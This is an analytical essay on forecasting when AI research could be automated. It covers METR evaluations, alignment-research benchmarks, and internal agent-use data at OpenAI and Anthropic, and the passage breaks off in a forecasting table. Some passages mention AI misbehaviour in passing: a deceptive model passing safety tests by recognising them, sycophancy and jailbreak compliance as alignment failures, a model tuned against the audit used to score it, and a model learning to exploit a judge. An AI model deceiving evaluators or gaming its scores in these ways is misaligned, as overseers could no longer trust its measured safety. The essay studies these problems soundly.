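METR is cautious about extrapolating from these results. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, said that hard-to-check tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. There are only a few such tasks, and a verdict such as "borderline above the bar" has no natural unit. Going from clearly below the bar to borderline above it could be most of the progress needed to design evaluations as well as METR's staff do, or only a small part of it, so two verdicts aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. The evidence supports a gap in AI performance between checkable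 and hard-to-check research tasks, but doesn't yet show whether the gap is closing.

Other tests show the same gap. On the open-ended research task that METR gave it in June, Mythos 5 judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff had needed done. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

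The newest models seem to follow the same pattern. METR (2026) concluded from tests in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. One of the main reasons was Mythos 5.2's performance on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

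### Two models, one task

Few research projects are yet left entirely to a model, so measuring how much a model helps its user is also useful. People are bad at estimating this, and they may choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids both problems by assigning people to models at random and giving everyone the same task.

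Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. RE-Bench had included a very similar task. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR describes as a speed-up of 1.8 times.

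Random assignment makes it much more likely that the model caused the difference, rather than the skill of whoever chose to use it. But this was a trial of the method, so 1.8 is best treated as a rough first estimate. The trial also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

The speed-up depends on how progress on the task slows over time. People using the older model might cut the script's running time by 60% in the first four hours and by only two more percentage points in the next four. A newer model that got people to 62% in four hours would then count as doubling their speed, although the script would be barely any faster than with the older model. If progress were steady, doubling the speed would mean twice as much improvement in the same time. Optimisation work often slows down because people find the easy savings first, so a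 speed-up of 1.8 could go with a fairly small difference in the final result.

### From one task to the rest of research

Making a script faster is real AI research engineering, and companies do a lot of it. It is also about as easy to check as research gets, because anyone can time the script before and after, small improvements show up immediately, and METR had already chosen running time as the thing to improve. In the list of phases from Epoch AI and OpenAI, the task is nearly all Build, with some Run.

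How much such a gain speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the project consists of similar work, and on whether a researcher can do more of that work in place of the rest. Economists have a standard formula for this. Let *β* now be the share of a researcher's time that the faster kind of work used to take, and *g* the speed-up on it. The overall speed-up is then

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*s* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*s* − 1))

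where *s* measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and the researcher divides time between them in the best way. If *s* is close to 0, every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If *s* is 2, they replace each other fairly easily, as when a researcher runs a hundred quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which three to run. At exactly 1 the formula becomes *g* to the power *β*.

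The table assumes that the faster work used to take 30% of the researcher's time.

| How easily the work substitutes | Overall speed-up if *g* = 1.8 | Overall speed-up if *g* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (*s* near 0) | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| Somewhat (*s* = 1) | 1.19 | 2.0 |
| Easily (*s* = 2) | 1.24 | 3.7 |

For a gain the size of METR's, the overall speed-up only rises from 15% to 24% as *s* goes from 0 to 2. With a tenfold gain, the choice of *s* matters much more. If researchers can't substitute at all, even infinitely fast engineering would make the project only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. The disagreement about whether faster coding leads to much faster research will therefore probably grow as models improve, unless somebody measures how far researchers can substitute experiments for thought.

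The formula assumes that the model doesn't help with the other 70%, which is surely too pessimistic, since models also help people read papers, check calculations and draft plans. But we can't estimate that speed-up from the pilot, because the speed-up on tasks with a clear score may be very different from the speed-up on tasks without one. The model might even slow people down on tasks without a clear score, if it suggests plausible but uninformative experiments and they spend a week running them.

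METR's design could measure this directly. METR would randomly assign each researcher one of two models and give them all the same vague question, such as why a training method works on small models but fails on larger ones. Experts would then judge the reports without knowing which model each researcher had used. Expert judgments are less consistent than time measurements, so METR would need many more participants to detect the same gain. It would also have to give them more than eight hours, since a bad choice of experiment may take days to become apparent.

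## Tests on alignment research tasks

OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher to be able to do alignment research too, but it wrote in September 2026 that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. If skill at AI research carries over to alignment research, a forecast of when one will be automated can nearly serve as a forecast for the other. If it doesn't, companies could automate capabilities research well before alignment research.

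### Which alignment tasks have a score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the results. "Crisp" tasks are roughly the checkable ones. "Fuzzy" tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to judge. For example, nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognise buses in photographs. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The table gives examples of alignment work, from easiest to hardest to check.

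| Task | How people can judge the result |
| --- | --- |
| Write the code for an experiment | Run it |
| Train a model to refuse disguised harmful requests | Score it on a benchmark of such requests |
| Choose between two research proposals | Ask experts, who often disagree |
| Assess an argument about how a very capable model would reason | Ask experts, who may share the same mistakes |
| Forecast the risks from future systems | Wait until the systems exist |

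Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research. Researchers can improve a model's mathematics by training it, testing it and trying again. But an alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, and nobody can safely give it that chance. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much they can learn from these about the model they care about.

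Combining results from several tests is also hard, because the tests may not be independent. Suppose a deceptive model has a 20% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.03% chance of passing all five. But if it passes by recognising tests, and recognises either all five or none, that chance is 20%. Someone who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 600, even if every test result was correct.

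Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers make the same kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

### Alignment failures with benchmarks

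In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure. The failures include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

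The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. They took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on larger models.

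Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The researchers covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that a long search guided by scores beats a single expert guess, but very weak evidence that the agents have better ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which the agents had found in the literature.

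In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been using this same audit to improve its data, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

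Models can also be good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated this skill from coding by having each model describe experiments and interpret the results while a fixed coding agent carried them out. The eight tasks were mostly capabilities research but included protecting a model from adversarial prompts. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, every experiment produced a score, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems.

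### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a kind of judgment that has no such score. The study, which came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, asked whether models could tell which proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for.
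2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals. A 1 meant typical of a language model, and a 5 meant as good as one from a full-time safety researcher. Four researchers scored each proposal.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence.
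5. Each model read both proposals in a pair, along with the researchers' instructions, and predicted which one that researcher had preferred.

Baig and colleagues measured how much the researchers agreed by comparing each one's preferences with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Preferences | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| All, before discussion | 53% |
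| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Discussion helped only when the researchers were strongly confident. They disagreed most often because they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise (23% of cases). In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

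Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Released | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |

General capability did not predict this ranking. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but here they did no better than guessing and ranked below Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper model.

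But the ranking may be mostly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score about five points above or below 50%. If 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to beat the worst by about 19 points, which is the actual gap between Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the benchmark is too small to show whether more capable models have better research judgment. The finding that models as a group fall well short of 77% is much more reliable.

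Some of the shortfall arose because models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time if it could see the question and 47% if it couldn't, though there were only 18 such pairs. On the 74 pairs with different questions, it was right 69% of the time when it could see the questions, compared with 76% for the researchers.

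A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models hadn't. This seems right. Researchers working alone barely agreed with one another, so the 77% comes from people who had talked to a colleague, on pairs selected for being clear. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long for a decision about a four-month project.

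Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial from December 2025. They had a model write 40 proposals, picked the two they liked best and entered them in a real selection round, without revealing that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that either was written by a model.

### Rating arguments

Alignment researchers also have to assess arguments about questions that experiments can't yet settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of this skill. The main one, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI. As Epoch AI explains, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings of the arguments and human experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts don't fully agree, so even an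 excellent judge would score only about 85.

The other two benchmarks test decision theory and consistency. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A.

Opus 5, which did no better than guessing on the research proposals, scored highest on the index, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate the maximum at about 91, and scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which introduced LMCA, found that scores on it matched models' general capabilities well, although letting models reason at length typically didn't help. The match isn't perfect, since Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on the index.

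The ranking claim therefore seems roughly true for rating arguments, but we can't yet tell whether it holds for choosing proposals. A single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a model could do well partly by matching Cooper's taste. But where several experts rated the same argument, they agreed with one another more than models agreed with them, which fits METR's result with philosophical arguments.

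### Training a better judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether expert ratings can improve a model's judgment. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on arguments from LMCA. The model had to rate each argument from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. Training made ratings close to the expert's more likely and penalised large errors much more than near misses.

On arguments that weren't in its training data, the fine-tuned model closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8. The researchers divided the arguments into training and test sets in five ways, and the model improved every time.

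Most of the gain came from recognising bad arguments, especially ones that models wrote. The table covers arguments in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the bad arguments | Number | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Fine-tuned model rated 0.9 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by models | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 10% | 0% |

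The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. The improvement didn't shrink when the researchers paraphrased the arguments, which suggests that training did more than teach the model to distrust particular wording. But the difference between the two rows may be exaggerated. AI judges had filtered LMCA's model-written arguments, so the bad ones that remained were more likely to be the kind that such judges overrate.

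A judge that rejects bad arguments would be a useful filter. Choosing the best of several good arguments is harder and probably matters more for directing research, but there is less evidence that training improved this skill.

The training needed very little data. Training on only 262 of the 343 arguments in one training set, but with more passes through the data, cut the model's error on the test set from 0.111 to 0.053. A few hundred ratings can hardly teach a model philosophy, so Qwen probably had much of the ability already.

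The next step would be to reward a second model for writing arguments that the judge rates highly. The researchers expect this to be hard, because the second model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of arguing better.

### A lasting gap or a delay

Many people doubt that developers can train models to have research taste, because feedback is slow and even peer reviewers often fail to recognise important work. If AI judges and quick human opinions are poor substitutes for that feedback, models' research taste could stay weak for a long time.

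One reply is that a task can look untrainable just because current models are bad at it. In a 2018 experiment, two programs argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing pixels to a judge that saw only six of them. Twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce this experiment in code, and a correct version had to meet 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown years of failure and then sudden success. But the number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. By o3, the code was mostly correct, with subtle errors such as a missing minus sign that made the two programs cooperate instead of compete.

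In 2023 the list of requirements would have been little use for training, because the attempts were so poor that they would all have scored about the same. Once models could write partly correct versions, the same list could have provided rewards.

This is a good reason to be careful with verdicts such as METR's that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, because designs can improve for years before anyone would use one. It helps less with the problem of slow feedback, because the list of 14 requirements was based on an experiment that already existed. Nobody can write such a list for a research direction whose value is still unknown.

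Jaffe and Sherburn have more direct evidence. On four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method, so models had to find their own ways to measure progress. The table gives each model's efficiency relative to the human experts, where 1 means the model needed as much computing time as the experts to reach the same result.

| Model | With the score | Without the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
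| Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost at least half of their efficiency when the score was hidden, but the newer one kept its lead. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so the loss equals only about three or four months of progress. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. If the result holds up, it supports expecting a delay, at least for choosing experiments once somebody has set a goal.

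Choosing the goal could be different. A member of the *TASTE* team wrote on LessWrong that it is uncertain whether good taste on checkable problems will generalise to hard-to-check ones. They also doubted that training on one hard-to-check benchmark helps much with others, since models would probably be much better by now if it did.

Developers could instead train on experts' preferences directly, even though experts often disagree. Suppose each researcher picks the better of two proposals 62% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers will then agree on about 53% of pairs (0.62² + 0.38²), which matches how often they agreed before discussion. The majority view of 25 such researchers would be right almost 90% of the time. At six minutes per proposal, roughly what the researchers spent before their discussions, this would take five hours of expert time per pair, which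 is feasible for a few hundred pairs. However, 53% is so close to chance that the researchers' first impressions may contain no useful information.

Adding more judges also wouldn't correct a mistake they all make. If most safety researchers overrate the same kind of project, a model trained on their preferences will overrate it too. To check for this, a fellowship could fund some proposals that researchers rated poorly and some they rated well, then ask people who hadn't seen the ratings to compare the results. With four-month projects, this could take less than a year, but it would miss benefits that took longer to appear.

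## Records of AI use inside AI companies

Evaluators chose the tasks in all of these tests. AI companies also have records of the tasks their own researchers give to AI agents every day. These are closer to the work whose automation is being forecast, and they include vague and tedious jobs that rarely appear in benchmarks. The drawback is that researchers choose what to delegate, and the models, tools and staff keep changing.

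### How OpenAI measures success

In September 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of its researchers' use of coding agents, and it published another in November. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

By mid-August, the organisation's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. These figures measure effort, since time spent on a failed idea adds as much to the total as time spent on a successful one.

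To measure success, OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify past sessions. The classifier estimates how long the task would have taken a person, whether the agent succeeded, and whether anyone had to intervene. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
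| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents can also be useful when they need help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If agents complete 20% of such tasks alone, and these are less than half of their successes, they complete more than 40% with or without help. OpenAI has since updated its method, so we can't combine the two reports more precisely.

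The September figures omit tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If it can't determine the outcome of 30 tasks out of 100, and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The omitted tasks probably include many of the hard-to-check ones, which forecasters most need to know about.

### Monitoring, coding and planning

Agents' success rate varied a lot with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Someone forecasting only from models' excellent results on programming benchmarks would probably have expected the opposite.

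Task length may explain some of this difference, if monitoring jobs tend to be shorter. Serving code also has to work with OpenAI's own systems and handle many requests quickly, so a program that passes a simple test may still be useless. In either case, "coding" is too broad a category for predicting which parts of AI research an agent can do.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring runs increased notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

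Planning's small share of agents' output is weaker evidence about their planning ability than it seems. OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision to abandon a project may take one paragraph while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share even if agents made every decision. Researchers may also prefer to make these decisions themselves, whether or not an agent could. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but this division of work doesn't show how well agents would do these tasks.

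The increase in technical help is easier to believe because researchers' behavior has also changed. They now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved their questions to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

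### When researchers delegate different tasks

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show how much the agents themselves improved. Such changes can raise or lower the figures. The following example uses invented numbers for tasks that would all take a person two to four hours.

| | March | October, easier mix | October, harder mix |
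| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on routine tasks | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Success on difficult tasks | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of tasks that are routine | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Overall success | 35% | 50% | 35% |

With the easier mix, overall success rises by 15 points although the agents haven't improved. With the harder mix, the agents have improved by 15 points on both kinds of task, but overall success stays the same because researchers now trust them with more difficult work.

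Some evidence suggests that people are giving agents more ambitious tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise since the start of the year in the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had asked it for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. If researchers at OpenAI have also been choosing harder tasks of a given length, the agents have improved more than the figures suggest.

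But researchers also learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, and they get better at writing instructions. Both would raise the success rate without any change in the model. I can only guess how large these effects are, but OpenAI could test for them by keeping a sample of the requests from March and giving them to October's agents, with the code as it was in March. This would hold the mix of tasks and the instructions fixed.

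### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published less about how well its agents do on individual tasks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, 130 employees estimated how much the Mythos Preview model increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

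Surveys like this are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied partly on a staff survey, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty it had getting calibrated answers to similar questions in earlier research. In a November survey, OpenAI instead asked what people would give up to keep their coding agents. The median researcher said 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This question makes people consider a trade-off, but only a hypothetical one.

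### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly the company's models improve, instead of relying on what people say about their productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly took this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

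METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
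| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

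METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

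*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what redaction can hide. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was only slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was probably too high, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but didn't show how close it was to two.

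The assessment surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that many people moved their forecasts earlier. Cotra, describing colleagues' research, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

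There is much less public evidence about alignment research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. At OpenAI, weeks of work contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so the increase reflects where people worked rather than how much AI helped them.

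### How progress can double despite weak spots

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. This is compatible with a doubling of the pace, because people can do the parts that agents can't.

Suppose a project used to take 100 days: 50 for writing code and running experiments, 30 for analysis and 20 for deciding what to do. If agents make the first part five times as fast and the second twice as fast, but don't help with decisions, the project takes 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 days. That is 2.2 times as fast, even though the agents have no research taste. Decisions now take 44% of the time, up from 20%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

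Agents can also save time on tasks they usually fail, if the failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes ten minutes, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task anyway. The table gives the researcher's average time in minutes, which would be 180 without an agent.

| Agent's success rate | Checking takes 15 minutes | Checking takes an hour |
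| --- | --- | --- |
| 79% | 63 | 108 |
| 46% | 122 | 167 |
| 25% | 160 | 205 |

An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time saves a little time only if its work is quick to check, and otherwise wastes time. Hard-to-check tasks are less worth delegating because agents tend to be worse at them and each failure takes longer to discover. An increase in success from 25% to 46% could make delegation worthwhile for many of these tasks at once, in which case use would rise suddenly after a long period of steady improvement.

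METR's estimate also covers only progress on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. If agents mostly help researchers raise scores on checkable tasks, Anthropic's index could rise twice as fast while the research judgement of the company's models improved no faster than before.

### Naam's comparison

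Naam argues that records from inside the companies contradict the usual forecasts. He compared two estimates of a model's 80% time horizon. The first uses the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict the time horizon METR would have measured. The second uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use agents.

| Source of the longer horizon | Relative to OpenAI's data | Relative to Google's data |
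| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks, for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmarks, for the best model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The benchmark horizon for the best model was 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October.

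One rough check is to fit METR's S-shaped curve to the two success rates OpenAI published for each month, treating the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Internal horizon | March | October | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure for 80% is close to Naam's, so his arithmetic seems sound. But that figure requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, and two points per month are very few for fitting a curve. The figures for 50% are more reliable and show much faster growth. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown nearly fourfold in those seven months. Internal progress was therefore slower than METR's trend at both success rates, but only moderately so at 50%.

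### Are the two horizons comparable?

Naam's post responds to three objections: that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The first objection has some merit, because METR did not measure the benchmark horizons in this comparison. Small errors in converting an index score into hours can become large for the newest models, and even direct measurements can be unstable. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose above 270 hours when cheating counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, and METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. The objection about Anthropic is less relevant to the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves.

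Researchers may ask an agent to do something impossible, such as fixing a bug that is really a hardware fault or finding an effect that doesn't exist. This is less of a problem for METR's tasks, because METR takes its human times from successful attempts, so somebody has usually shown that the task can be done. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. If 15% were impossible, excluding them would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon for October from 16 minutes to about 33. The adjusted horizon would also have nearly doubled since March. Impossible tasks could explain a factor of two in the gap and a good part of its widening.

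Familiarity with the code could explain more. METR's contractors, who were new to its code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take someone who already knows the code, an hour in OpenAI's records could correspond to 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. That would reduce the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

The two measures also define success differently. OpenAI's figures count only tasks completed without intervention, and a researcher may intervene because they forgot to mention something or changed their mind. METR's tasks come with fairly complete instructions. But METR's automatic scoring accepts some work that a colleague would reject, which makes the benchmark horizon too long.

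The ratio is similar in Google's data, so a fault in OpenAI's classifier is less likely to explain the gap. But staff at both companies know their own code and sometimes ask for the impossible, so the similarity does little to rule out the other explanations.

Counting partial success can also make results on the same work look quite different. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. In a time horizon, a report that is two thirds right counts as a failure, although a colleague might find it useful as a draft.

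A large part of Naam's gap could therefore come from differences in what the two numbers measure. But Naam is right that the internal figures are a better guide than the benchmark horizon to how much work agents can take over at OpenAI, because the people now doing that work know the code.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the ratio is stable. A constant ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace, which would shift a forecast date modestly. If internal horizons keep growing more slowly than METR's, the delay will get longer every year. We can't tell which is happening from seven months of data in which researchers were free to change what they delegated. OpenAI could narrow the question by running its classifier on agents' attempts at METR's tasks and by having METR's contractors time a sample of OpenAI's internal tasks.

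## How forecasts get from task scores to dates

Seven months of OpenAI's records can't settle whether agents' real work is keeping pace with benchmarks, but a forecaster has to assume something about it to name a date. A typical forecast has four steps:

1. *Extend a trend.* The forecaster assumes that a measure such as METR's time horizon will keep growing as it has. The ranking claim makes this relevant to research, because it implies that later models on the trend will also be better researchers.
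2. *Choose a threshold.* The forecaster decides which score would mean that a model can do a researcher's job. This is the level claim.
3. *Add an allowance.* Real research is messier than the tests, so the forecaster raises the threshold or moves the date back. A fixed allowance requires the pace claim, since otherwise the gap will have changed by the time models reach the threshold.
4. *Convert automation into speed.* The forecaster estimates how much faster AI progress becomes once models do part of the work. None of the four claims covers this step, which depends on how the parts of research fit together.

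The training claim also matters for the first step. If the trend comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and that training doesn't make models better at choosing experiments, the trend could continue for years without producing a good researcher.

The following example starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly what METR found. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours. The allowance of 33 is Naam's ratio between benchmark horizons and the horizons he inferred from OpenAI's records.

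| Assumptions | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold of one working year, no allowance | July 2028 |
| Threshold of three working years, no allowance | January 2029 |
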